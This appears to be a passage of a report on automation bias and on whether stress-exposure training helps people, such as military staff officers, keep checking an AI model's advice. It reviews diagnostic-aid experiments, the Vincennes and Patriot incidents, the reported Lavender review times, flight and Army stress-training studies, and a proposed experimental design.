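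Among the students with 20 correct diagnoses, those who had experienced an early failure opened 97.4% of the readings they needed for a full check, compared with 92.0% for those who had not. The difference lasted for the whole two hours. Their trust in the aid fell sharply after the failure and recovered over the next two blocks of correct diagnoses, though it never reached the other group's level. After regaining much of that trust, they still checked the aid almost perfectly. A course should aim for this outcome, because the officer can think well of the model and still open the reports.

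Two of the 44 students with an earlier failure followed the later wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 of the 44 without one. Manzey and colleagues report this difference as significant (p < 0.03), but Fisher's exact test, which suits such small counts better, gives a p-value of about 0.05. The results are less encouraging when broken down by length of the correct run.

| Correct diagnoses before the final wrong one | Followed it, no earlier failure | Followed it, one earlier failure |
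|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Nearly all the benefit appeared in the students who had seen only five correct diagnoses since the early failure. After 20, the groups differed by one student. The counts are too small to establish whether the protection fades or lasts. They also don't support the idea that a longer run of good advice makes people more careless, since students with no earlier failure made fewer errors after 20 correct diagnoses than after five.

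Twenty correct answers in a row is a short run in operations. If its errors are unrelated, an aid that is right 98% of the time has about a two-in-three chance of getting 20 consecutive answers right. An officer who handles 20 recommendations a day would often go several days without seeing an error, and the two-hour experiment cannot show how she would respond to the aid's advice by then.

The students also learned about the aid's mistakes from the warning light, which stayed red if they ordered the wrong repair. The officer may never find out what the trucks were carrying if she reports rockets and an air strike destroys them. Her later experience can strengthen her training only if somebody tells her which recommendations were wrong.

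### Opening the evidence without taking it in

In the sleep-loss experiment, most of the rested students who followed a wrong diagnosis had not opened the readings. A course could drill people to open them, but that would not have been enough in another experiment by Manzey and colleagues.

Forty-two students used one of three versions of a diagnostic aid, while another 14 worked without it. One version only gave a diagnosis, another added a list of repair steps, and the third also carried out the steps after the student confirmed. After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one, and 18 of the 42 students followed it. The proportion who followed it did not differ significantly between versions. Of the 14 students without the aid, 13 identified the same fault correctly.

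Eleven of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. Students who caught the error spent more time on each reading than they had with correct diagnoses, while those who followed it spent the same time as usual, which suggests that nothing on the screen surprised them.

To find out what such people had noticed, the researchers in the 88-student experiment stopped the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected the final diagnosis, and asked what the readings had shown. Of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, six had not checked it fully. The other five had, but four of them could not correctly report what they had seen. Three said that the flow of nitrogen was normal, as it would have been if the aid had been right, when it was much lower. Only one of the 11 knew about the contradiction and followed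 the aid anyway. Of the 77 students who caught the error, four failed to recall all the readings.

Manzey and colleagues call this looking but not seeing. They explain it as people continuing to perform a check after they have stopped paying attention to its results. But the recall test came after the decision, so some of the four may have read the number correctly and later misremembered it in a way that fitted their choice. Either way, as in the prescribing experiment, counting what people opened would not have revealed the problem.

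This matters for a checking routine that tells the officer to open two source reports. She could keep opening them for months but gradually stop reading them. Asking her to write down one fact from each report before comparing it with the model's summary would at least let an instructor see when she had opened a report without reading it. None of these experiments tested this, and the writing would take up some of her three minutes.

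### Which checks people drop first

People also drop some parts of a check sooner than others. In the 56-student experiment, students with an aid kept opening about 93.5% of the strictly necessary readings throughout two hours of correct advice, while opening fewer and fewer of those that were useful but not essential. Manzey and colleagues consider this sensible, since it saved effort without making the diagnoses worse.

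Students also checked less thoroughly when a check took more effort. They completed 97.6% of the check when two readings were enough, 93.1% when they needed three or four, and 91.1% when they also had to adjust the system and watch how it responded. On these hardest checks, students whose aid carried out the repairs for them did less of the check than the others, usually opening the readings but leaving out the adjustments.

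Similarly, the officer may keep opening the drone images, which takes a click, but stop calling the patrol to ask what it saw. If her routine contains one laborious step that separates rockets from food, that is the step she is most likely to drop, even on a quiet day. A deadline would presumably make her more likely to drop it, although this experiment had no deadline.

Checking also takes skill, which could decline if the aid does most of the task. The results for skill were better. When the students had to work without the aid again in the last 40 minutes, they diagnosed faults faster than they had at the start and just as accurately. But students whose aid had controlled the system for them during repairs did not improve at controlling it by hand as the others did. An officer who keeps judging evidence for herself will probably keep that skill for a while. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge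 that such effects develop over months and years in real work, while their students had a few hours.

### Professionals and the limits of training

Long professional training doesn't make people immune to automation bias. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a simulated engine fire in which an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not burning. Three-quarters of the pilots using it did so, compared with a quarter of those using a traditional checklist. The paper also cites research in which wrong advice made radiologists at every level of experience read mammograms less accurately, and a study in which experienced pilots made more omission errors than inexperienced ones.

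Manzey and colleagues review another aviation experiment, in which pilots had an aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft. Accurate advice helped them, but when the advice was inaccurate they did worse than pilots with no aid, often because they followed it even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. The harm was greater when the aid recommended an action than when it only indicated where the ice was. Pilots practise for such emergencies, but these studies don't show that they had practised with an aid that gave wrong advice.

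Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, and that practice alone cannot overcome complacency. The experiments on practice with errors, in which Manzey also took part, are consistent with this because they reduced the bias without eliminating it. Two of the 44 students who had met an early failure still followed the second wrong diagnosis. The review's conclusion also fits the evidence on instructions, since every student in these experiments had received a warning.

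Training that reduces errors can still leave a commander with many of them if her unit handles many recommendations. If training cut the share of wrong recommendations that officers accept from 20% to 5%, a unit that received 200 wrong recommendations a month would still act on ten. These rates are only illustrative. They resemble those in the 88-student experiment, but students facing one surprising diagnosis are a poor guide to the monthly rate in a headquarters.

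### Adding stress after training

The experiments on practice with errors tested people in the same calm laboratory where they had trained. *Adaptability of Training in Simulated Process Control* (Hockey, Sauer and Wastell, 2007) added stress and unfamiliar problems after training. Two groups trained for six hours on the Cabin Air Management System, the simulation from which the Berlin researchers developed theirs. One group's training emphasised knowledge of how the system worked, while the other's emphasised the use of procedures. Both groups then ran the system for three hours, with noise during the middle hour, and dealt with familiar and unfamiliar faults.

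Instructors training the officer face the same choice between teaching a fixed checking rule and teaching how the model goes wrong. Writers on flight training cite the experiment by Hockey and colleagues to support teaching how a system works, especially for non-routine situations.

The experiment usefully placed the noisy hour between two quiet ones. If people did worse only in that hour, neither growing tiredness nor continuing practice could easily explain it. But the experiment tested how well people managed faults, not how they treated a recommendation. Training that holds up under noise might also fail during an attack or after a night awake, since Broadbent found that different stresses impair people in different ways.

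McGuire and Bernkopf's mock-interview study and the Berlin sleep-loss experiment come closer to the officer's situation, because people practised with automated advice before the pressure began. Pressure did not clearly make them follow more of the advice in either study. But neither study compared people who had experienced an aid's errors in practice with people who had not, so they can't show that training was the reason. Working under pressure might also weaken a trained routine, since people in the puzzle experiment seemed to keep hurrying after the countdown clocks were removed.

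### The Vincennes: correct data, wrong reading

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes, which was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system, which used radar and other data to track nearby aircraft, recorded the airliner climbing and sending a civilian identification code. But crew members reported an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards the ship. An early reading of a military code, probably from a different aircraft at the airport the airliner had just left, had misled them.

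The captain had only a few minutes between the airliner's take-off and the decision to fire. US Navy investigators concluded that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of data may have played a major role.

The crew did not rely too much on the system's advice and, if anything, used its data too little. The system did not recommend treating the aircraft as a diving fighter, and its altitude readings showed that the aircraft was climbing. Teaching crews to trust such systems less because of this case would train them against the wrong error.

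The crew's mistake resembles that of the Berlin students who remembered a normal flow of nitrogen. In both cases people had the right number in front of them and reported one that fitted what they already believed. The students' belief came from the aid, while the crew's came from a shipmate's early report and the battle around them. A checking routine has to guard against both sources of belief, because the officer may have heard from the commander that rockets are on the way before she opens the first report.

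### The Patriot losses: a habit that held

The Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. During the Iraq War in 2003, Patriot units fired on a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. Jovchevski and colleagues recount that operators acted on the system's classification of the aircraft as threats, although they had noticed errors in some of its displays.

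The system had classified the Tornado as an incoming anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters. According to the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, the battery's crew had about a minute to decide. They sent an electronic request for identification and got no reply, probably because the equipment on the aircraft had failed. Both the classification and the missing reply suggested a threat, so the crew fired in what they believed was self-defence. The system later classified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

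The inquiry found that the crew were fully trained, but that their training had focused on generic threats rather than the threats they would face in Iraq or how to recognise false alarms. The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance in the war and found that the system operated largely automatically and that operators had learned in training to trust its software.

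The crews in these findings accepted the system's classifications because they had learned to, not because a good habit broke down under pressure. Such training makes sense against a heavy missile attack, when hesitation could kill the crew and the people they protect, but it was dangerous in a sky with many friendly aircraft and few enemy ones. The training lacked practice with false alarms. The Berlin experiments suggest that this practice would have to be specific, so practice with threats that the system failed to detect would probably not have helped.

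The F/A-18 was lost less than two weeks after the Tornado, so one well-publicised failure did not prevent a second. However, the crews were different, and nobody can say how many other false classifications were caught in between. The students whom the experimenters had only warned about missed alarms did little better, and most overlooked the first one they encountered.

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish, much as Skitka does, between skipping the evidence and discounting it. They call skipping it weak automation bias and treat it as a kind of negligence, and they call discounting it strong automation bias and treat it as undue deference. Students who looked at the evidence but did not know what it showed fit neither category well. The Patriot crews are also hard to place. They knew of some faulty displays, but that is weaker evidence than knowing that this particular track was a friendly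 aircraft.

### Seconds for each target

Since 2023 the debate about checking AI advice has moved to systems that recommend targets. The best-known reports concern Lavender, which Israeli forces used in the Gaza war to list people as potential targets. Jovchevski and colleagues cite 2024 reporting that analysts often approved its recommendations with minimal scrutiny, sometimes spending only a few seconds on each. The journalist Yuval Abraham based this account on interviews with unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, one of whom put the time at about 20 seconds.

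The Israeli military disputes the account. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of approved targets, and said analysts had to examine each target independently. The account is based on officers' recollections and the denial on official statements, and neither includes measured data on how long reviews took, how often the system was wrong or how often analysts rejected its recommendations.

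If the 20-second figure were typical, analysts would have little time for real checking. In the 56-student experiment, trained students working with an aid took 21 to 28 seconds on average to order the right repair after an alarm. They only had to compare a diagnosis with a few gauges whose meaning they had learned. Judging whether a person is a combatant requires far more evidence, much of it ambiguous. Still, a short final review could follow a longer examination by someone else, so one analyst's time doesn't show how carefully a force checks its targets.

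Some commentators describe Lavender as a case of automation bias, but Jovchevski and colleagues argue that if operators did not have enough time to verify a recommendation, or to act on what they found, the resulting deaths came from wrongful use or malicious misuse of the system. Better training may help an officer who has time to check recommendations but doesn't. If her commander allows only 20 seconds for each one, the remedy is to change the order or reduce the number of targets, because training won't help.

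Applied consistently, the argument also raises doubts about citing the Patriot losses as a tragic example of automation bias. A crew with a minute to decide and a missile apparently approaching had little chance to gather contrary evidence. The inquiry's findings about training and procedures may explain the losses better than any bias in the operators' judgment.

### Why incidents cannot isolate stress

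These cases are consistent with the idea that stress undoes good habits, but they can't test it, because several pressures and failures came together in each. The Vincennes crew was in a gun battle and faced a deadline, a misleading code and a false report from a shipmate. The Tornado did not answer the Patriot's identification request because of a problem with the aircraft's equipment, while the Patriot crew had a false classification, a minute to respond and training that favoured quick acceptance. Removing any one of these factors might have prevented the deaths, so investigators can list them but can't tell how much fear contributed.

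Investigators also see a biased sample of decisions. They rarely examine cases in which an operator under fire stopped to check and rejected a false alarm. Combat is likely to produce more incidents because operators make more decisions with live weapons there. If operators handled 10,000 recommendations in combat and 1,000 in live-fire exercises, and wrongly acted on one in 1,000 in both, investigators would find ten incidents in combat and one in exercises, even though stress made no difference.

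Inquiries also begin with a known outcome. Once investigators know that the track was a Tornado, the faulty displays look like a clear warning, but the crew may have seen similar oddities many times when nothing serious was wrong. A fair judgment of the crew's reliance would need to include how often such displays had been wrong before and how often the classification had been right.

An incident has no comparison group. Showing that stress changed how the Patriot crew treated the classification would require knowing what the same crew would have done with the same false track in a calm exercise. Given what the reviews found about their training, they might well have fired then too.

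## Does stress-exposure training help the lesson transfer?

Stress-exposure training helps people do trained tasks better under pressure, and in one study the benefit carried over to a new source of stress and to a new task. This is encouraging because instructors can't reproduce an attack on a headquarters, so the lesson has to transfer to conditions unlike those of training. But none of the experiments below gave trainees advice that was sometimes wrong. The training might help an officer reject a wrong answer from a model, or it might make her faster and more confident without making her more likely to check the answer.

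### Why the stress comes last

In *Stress Exposure Training*, Driskell and Johnston (1998) divide the training into three phases. They adapted it from stress inoculation training, which therapists developed to help people cope with pain, anger and phobias.

In the first phase, instructors tell trainees how stress will feel, what events to expect and what to do about them. Driskell and Johnston describe an experiment by Inzana and colleagues in which some people received this kind of briefing before a stressful decision task on a computer. They felt less anxious, were more confident and made fewer errors than people who had received only general instructions.

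The second phase teaches skills that suit the job. Some of the training makes people more resistant to stress, such as drilling a procedure well past the point where they can do it. Other training helps them compensate for effects they can't prevent, for example by noticing that their attention has drifted to their own worries and returning it to the task. Trainees may also practise two tasks at once, since even long practice at each task separately does not seem to help people do them together.

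In the third phase, trainees practise these skills while instructors gradually raise the stress towards the level the job will bring.

Driskell and Johnston introduce stress last because it can interfere with learning. An officer who doesn't yet know what rocket crates look like from the air will learn little by studying them for ten seconds while a siren sounds. They also cite research by the psychologist Giora Keinan, in which stress training worked only when trainees experienced some success. An officer who fails every exercise may mainly learn that she can't cope.

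*Stress Training Efficacy in an Aviation Context* (McClernon, 2009) summarises experiments in which Keinan and Nehemia Friedland tested the order of the training phases. People did best on a final stressful test if they had first learned the task, then experienced the source of stress by itself, and then practised the task under stress. Teaching the task and the coping skills separately, without the last step, was not enough.

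Stopping after calm practice can also leave people unprepared for time pressure. Driskell and Johnston cite an experiment by Zakay and Wooler in which training under normal conditions improved people's decisions under normal conditions but not under time pressure. The experiment is some of the most direct evidence that decision training can fail to transfer, although it did not involve a decision aid.

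Researchers disagree about how gradually to raise the stress. Driskell and Johnston favour small steps and moderate levels, because extreme stress leaves trainees little chance of success. McClernon points out that slow increases can lead trainees to expect less stress than they will meet.

### How large is the benefit?

*The Effect of Stress Inoculation Training on Anxiety and Performance* (Saunders, Driskell and colleagues, 1996) combined studies of the clinical version of stress-exposure training, including only those that compared trainees with a control group and followed the three-phase approach. An earlier review had covered more than 200 publications, but many were case studies or articles without data.

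They found that the training reduced anxiety about the task and anxiety in general at the time of the test, and improved performance under stress. The trainer's experience, the setting and the kind of trainee made no significant difference. That is useful for armed forces, where a staff sergeant is more likely than a psychologist to run the course. However, much of this research was about fears of things like public speaking, exams or medical procedures. Some control groups also had no contact with the trainers until the test, so part of the benefit may have come from attention and encouragement.

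Driskell and Johnston mention two earlier reviewers who argued that many stress treatments reduce the anxiety people report but hardly change how well they perform. An officer can therefore feel calmer after treatment and still forward a wrong summary.

Two other reviews looked at performance. According to McClernon, Johnston and Cannon-Bowers examined 37 studies of three-phase training and found a significant improvement in 67% of them. This count doesn't show how big the improvements were, and small studies can miss real ones. *Pressure Training for Performance Domains*, a later review that covers sport and law enforcement, estimates an average gain of 0.67 standard deviations after removing an outlier (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 1.12). If scores follow a bell curve, the average trained person would do better than about three-quarters of untrained people. Both novices and experienced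 performers benefited, but the review calls for tests of how long the gains last and whether they appear in real competition or work.

### A new stressor and a new task

Driskell, Johnston and Salas (2001), in *Does stress training generalize to novel settings?*, tested whether the benefit of stress training depends on the stress and the task that trainees practised. Driskell and Johnston's earlier chapter appears to describe the same work, as two experiments. In each, people did a laboratory task under stress before training, after training, and then again with one thing changed.

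In the first experiment, people trained under either noise or time pressure and then worked under the other. In the second, people trained on one of two tasks and then did the other under stress. Training lowered the stress people reported and improved their performance, and both benefits remained when the source of stress or the task changed.

Because each experiment swapped the conditions in both directions, the result can't come just from noise being easier to bear than a deadline, or from one task being easier than the other. Practice is harder to rule out, because everyone had done two trials before the third and people usually improve with repetition. The chapter's description of the design doesn't mention a group that repeated the tasks without stress training, which would show how much of the gain came from practice. The experiments also changed either the stress or the task, whereas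 an officer in her first week of operations may face new versions of both.

Driskell, Johnston and Salas explained the result by distinguishing the surface features of training from its structural features. Surface features are the particular examples and setting, such as a certain kind of problem or noise. Structural features are the underlying principles, such as how to return attention to the task after a distraction. Training can transfer to a setting that looks quite different if the principles still apply.

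This suggests that a reliance course could treat stress and mistakes differently. If handling stress is a general skill, practising with a countdown and recorded radio traffic could help prepare the officer for shelling. But the Berlin students' practice with mistakes did not carry over in the same way, so the mistakes in training would still have to match those she will meet.

### Cold water and a real aircraft

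McClernon, an Air Force officer doing doctoral research at the Naval Postgraduate School, tested the three phases on people who had never flown. In his first experiment, 20 novices learned to fly a simulator on instruments. Half then put a foot in water at 9°C, practised ways of coping with the cold, and flew the simulator with the foot still in the water. The other half spent the same time flying without the cold water.

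Everyone then took a final simulator test with a foot in the water. The stress-trained group flew more accurately overall (p = 0.040), with the clearest gains in turns, climbs and descents. They also reported less stress and showed fewer signs of it in their heartbeat and skin conductance. But they had already been exposed to the same cold water, so they may simply have got used to it.

McClernon, McCauley and colleagues (2011), in *Stress Training Improves Performance During a Stressful Flight*, ruled out that explanation by testing in a real aircraft. Thirty more novices, again split into two equal groups, had similar simulator training. One group received brief coping instructions to breathe normally, concentrate on the task instead of the discomfort, and pay close attention to the flight limits. The control group was told to rehearse the flying task mentally while the others had their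 feet in the water.

After a break of about ten minutes, each novice flew a small propeller aircraft with an instructor. The novices wore blinders that hid everything except the main flight display, and they had to make ten turns to given headings in 15 minutes. The stress-trained group flew more smoothly, according to the aircraft's recordings, and the instructors, who did not know which training each novice had received, rated that group higher. The difference in smoothness was large, about one standard deviation, though small experiments that find significant effects tend to overestimate them.

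Both groups found the flight stressful, and this time the trained group reported no less stress. McClernon and colleagues suggest that people adapt physically when the source of stress is the same in training and in the test, but that when it differs, they may instead learn to concentrate on the task while still feeling the stress. If so, an officer might keep checking the model's advice even with shaking hands, and instructors shouldn't judge a course by how calm she feels.

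McClernon and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how long the benefit lasts, because the flight took place straight after training. They also can't separate the effects of the coping instructions from those of the practice in cold water. *Stress effects on transfer from virtual environment flight training* (McClernon, 2009) summarises a third experiment, in which people with simulator training flew a real aircraft better than people with no training. This shows that simulator skills carry over to real flight, but it doesn't test stress training.

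### Eight Army squads

The Squad Overmatch programme used stress-exposure training outside the laboratory. *Toward Understanding Development of Team Resilience during Stress Exposure Training* (Johnston and Patton, 2022) describes about three and a half days of training for four US Army squads, 35 soldiers in all. The soldiers learned casualty care, teamwork, stress management and how to read a situation, then practised in two simulated and three live exercises that included roadside bombs, snipers, a suicide attack, and wounded soldiers and civilians. After each exercise, the squads reviewed their own mistakes.

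Johnston and Patton report that the stress-trained squads did better at casualty care than four other squads that had one day of standard tactical training. Observers also saw more teamwork among the stress-trained squads, and more of the behaviours that help a squad notice what is happening around it. Soldiers in the two groups reported about the same stress.

The result is encouraging because these were real squads preparing to deploy. But the comparison can't show that the stress itself helped, since the trained squads also had about two and a half more days of instruction and more practice in the skills that observers scored. Three and a half days of casualty care training without stress might have worked as well.

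Having only eight squads also limits what the experiment can show. Soldiers in the same squad share a leader and a medic, so 35 soldiers provide less evidence than 35 people trained separately. If researchers give each squad a single score and compare only the ranks, the strongest possible result is that all four trained squads beat all four control squads. In a two-sided test, a result that extreme would happen by chance about 3% of the time. If one control squad outscored just one trained squad, the figure would rise to about 6%, which is not statistically significant.

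The exercises may also have been less demanding than planned. The soldiers' anxiety rose during each one and fell afterwards, but they rated the mental effort as "somewhat easy" in the first exercise and "very easy" in the later ones. Soldiers may be reluctant to call anything hard, or they may have been practising skills they already had. Either way, the exercises don't show what happens when a soldier has more to do than she can manage.

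Larger trials are difficult to arrange. Johnston, Phillips and colleagues (2019), in *A Team Training Field Research Study*, note that researchers struggle to get access to teams that work in extreme conditions and that these teams have little time for training.

### When the rules change

*Task, person, and experiential characteristics drive the transfer of learning* (LaFollette, Frank and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of transfer in a computer game. The 241 participants collected energy from moving suns and defended a town against zombies. In one version, a sun or zombie's colour and size always meant the same thing. In the other, the meanings changed every 50 moves, although an on-screen key always showed the current ones. After five rounds, half of the participants unexpectedly switched to the version they had not practised.

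Before every round, half of the participants put a foot in ice water and did subtraction in front of an unfriendly experimenter. The others had lukewarm water and an easy counting task. The stressful procedure raised heart rate and blood pressure but made no detectable difference to average scores or speed while people were learning. People who switched from fixed rules to changing ones scored worse than people who stayed with the same rules.

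The experiment can't show whether practising under stress prepares people for stress. LaFollette and colleagues kept each person in the same condition throughout, so nobody trained calmly and then faced the stressful procedure, or the reverse. The stress also came before each round, not during it.

Its more useful lesson for reliance training is about rules that change. If the model's only mistakes in the exercises are misreadings of informants' accounts, the officer may learn to be careful only with informants. When the enemy starts jamming the drones, the mistakes will come from the drone data instead. She would have a harder problem than the players, because her screen would have no key showing the change. Instructors could prepare her by changing where the model goes wrong partway through the course.

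### Doing a task and doubting advice

These studies measured how accurately people flew, how well they treated casualties, how quickly or accurately they did a laboratory task, and how anxious they felt. Checking advice differs from these tasks because it takes time that someone else wants. A novice pilot under stress has no reason to stop controlling the aircraft, but an officer with a queue of recommendations saves three minutes each time she skips the source reports, and usually nothing bad happens.

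None of the programmes described here measured how often trainees accepted wrong advice. The experiments on practice with errors did, but without added stress. Neither line of research therefore covers the officer's case, which involves both wrong advice and stress, and three parts of ordinary stress training might even make her check advice less.

The first is the instruction to concentrate on the task and ignore distractions. It worked for the novice pilots because their task was obvious. If the officer thinks her task is to get an answer out on time, the patrol report is a distraction. Hockey's theory of effort leads to the same worry. Instructors would have to tell her explicitly that an answer isn't finished until it has been checked.

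Stress training also aims to build confidence, and people in the face-matching experiment relied on the system more when they doubted themselves. A more confident officer might therefore rely on her own judgment more often and reject more of the model's advice, both wrong and right. If the course made her confident in the model instead, she might accept more of both. A course that teaches people to feel in control could also weaken the extra caution that the sleepless Berlin students showed.

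Third, stress training often teaches people to decide quickly. Driskell and Johnston describe a study in which people learned either to analyse all the options or to search unsystematically, consider only a few and decide quickly. The second group did better on a realistic task with time pressure and ambiguous data. Driskell and Johnston conclude that instructors should teach simplifying rules of thumb for such conditions. Accepting the model's answer is a very simple rule of thumb, so this kind of training could encourage it.

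This advice conflicts with a checking routine less than it seems to. In the earlier example, the officer with an hour for 20 recommendations did better by checking six carefully than by rushing all 20. "Check a few properly" is also a simple rule that suits a short deadline. But she has to pick the right six and notice when the model has become less reliable, and the fast-decision study did not test those skills.

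Heavy drill could make the routine harder to drop. Driskell and Johnston cite a study in which soldiers kept practising taking apart and reassembling a machine gun well after they could do it correctly, and made 65% fewer errors than a control group eight weeks later. But Driskell and Johnston warn that such drill can make people repeat a response after it has stopped being correct. An officer who has drilled opening the two sets of drone images might keep opening them after the enemy has jammed the drones. A better drill would require her to consult a fixed number of independent sources but let her choose which.

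### The three phases for a headquarters staff

For the officer and the colleagues who share her model, the first phase could take an hour. Instructors would show how deadlines and lost sleep have affected people with similar aids, including some who opened the evidence but didn't take it in. They would also describe what she is likely to notice in herself, such as a pounding heart, which may make a warning of rockets feel more believable but is not evidence about what is in the trucks. Finally, they would tell her what to do when she doesn't have time for a full check.

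In the second phase, the staff would learn the checking routine, including a written note from each report, in calm conditions without time pressure. They would practise on wrong answers and on summaries that leave something out, and decide who checks which reports. Each person would move on only after catching most of the errors.

The third phase would add pressure in steps. The figures below are invented, and a real course would have to adjust them by trial.

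| Step | Time available | Other demands |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ten minutes for each recommendation | none |
| 2 | five minutes for each recommendation | radio traffic to follow and record |
| 3 | three minutes for each recommendation | radio traffic, and a commander asking for the answer |
| 4 | one hour for 20 recommendations | the same, before dawn, with recorded shelling |

Some of the advice has to be wrong at every step, because staff who practised under pressure with advice that was always right would learn that accepting it in a hurry works. The puzzle experiment suggested that they could keep this habit on quiet days.

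Choosing how much of the advice should be wrong is harder. If the model makes a mistake in one case out of ten, as it might in operations, an officer needs 100 recommendations to see ten mistakes, which takes five hours at three minutes each. Doubling the error rate halves the time but teaches her that the model is worse than it is, which could lead her to reject good advice later. Instructors could use the higher rate and tell trainees it is higher than in operations, then finish with exercises at the true rate. Even at the doubled rate, showing ten mistakes would take two and a half hours, more than three times as long as the Marine Corps' 45-minute AI course.

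After each exercise, the staff should also learn which of the AI's recommendations were wrong and which correct ones they rejected. Unless rejecting correct recommendations lowers the score, a trainee could score perfectly by rejecting everything. The squads in Squad Overmatch reviewed their own performance after each exercise, and a headquarters staff could do the same with a list of its decisions.

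### The missing experiment

To test whether stress-exposure training helps, researchers could train officers to check advice in calm conditions or under rising stress, then test them in calm conditions or under stress, giving four groups. Everyone would first learn the routine in calm conditions. The two kinds of training would then have the same length, the same recommendations and the same mistakes. Squad Overmatch did not match its training in this way, so its result can't be credited to stress.

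The test should come weeks after the training and use a source of stress that nobody has practised with. Each officer would judge a series of mostly correct recommendations, with one wrong one near the end, so that she has time to become less vigilant. The main measure would be the share of officers who accept the wrong recommendation, which is a commission error. Researchers would also record which reports each officer opened, what she remembered of them, how often she rejected correct advice and how well she kept up with the radio.

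The table shows four ways the commission errors might come out. The percentages are invented.

| Possible result | Calm training, calm test | Stress training, calm test | Calm training, stressful test | Stress training, stressful test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stress training protects the lesson | 20% | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| the calm lesson holds without it | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| stress training teaches haste | 20% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
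| people do best in the conditions they trained in | 20% | 40% | 40% | 20% |

A standard analysis would look for an interaction, meaning that the effect of the training depends on the test conditions. The interaction is the same in the first and third rows, because in both, stress training lowers errors by 20 points more in the stressful test than in the calm one. But in the third row, this difference arises because the training raises errors by 20 points in the calm test and has no effect in the stressful one. Researchers would therefore have to compare the groups' error rates in each test before recommending the course.

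Testing officers only under stress keeps the study to a manageable size. Researchers would need about 80 officers in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in commission errors from 40% to 20% at the usual 5% significance level. They would need about 200 in each group if errors fell from 20% to 10%. A commander would learn from such a study which course to choose, but not whether stress training helps specifically under stress or is just better training in general.

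For the full experiment, researchers need about 140 officers in each of the four groups, or roughly 565 in all, to detect the interaction in the first row of the table. If one in five doesn't return for the delayed test, they have to recruit about 700. If stress training removed only half of the extra errors, so that the last figure in the first row was 30%, they would need about 600 in each group.

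The study would need fewer officers if each one received several wrong recommendations. With ten per officer and a correlation of 0.2 between her responses, about 40 officers per group might be enough. But the test would then train the officers, as the first missed alarm did in the Berlin experiments. Researchers could use the response to the first wrong recommendation as the main result and the later responses to study how people recover.

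Training whole staffs together would again raise the number of participants needed. With five people in each staff and the same modest correlation between colleagues, the first row would require about 50 staffs per group, or about 200 in total, compared with the eight squads in Squad Overmatch. Testing officers one at a time is more practical, but it leaves out colleagues who might have read the patrol report.
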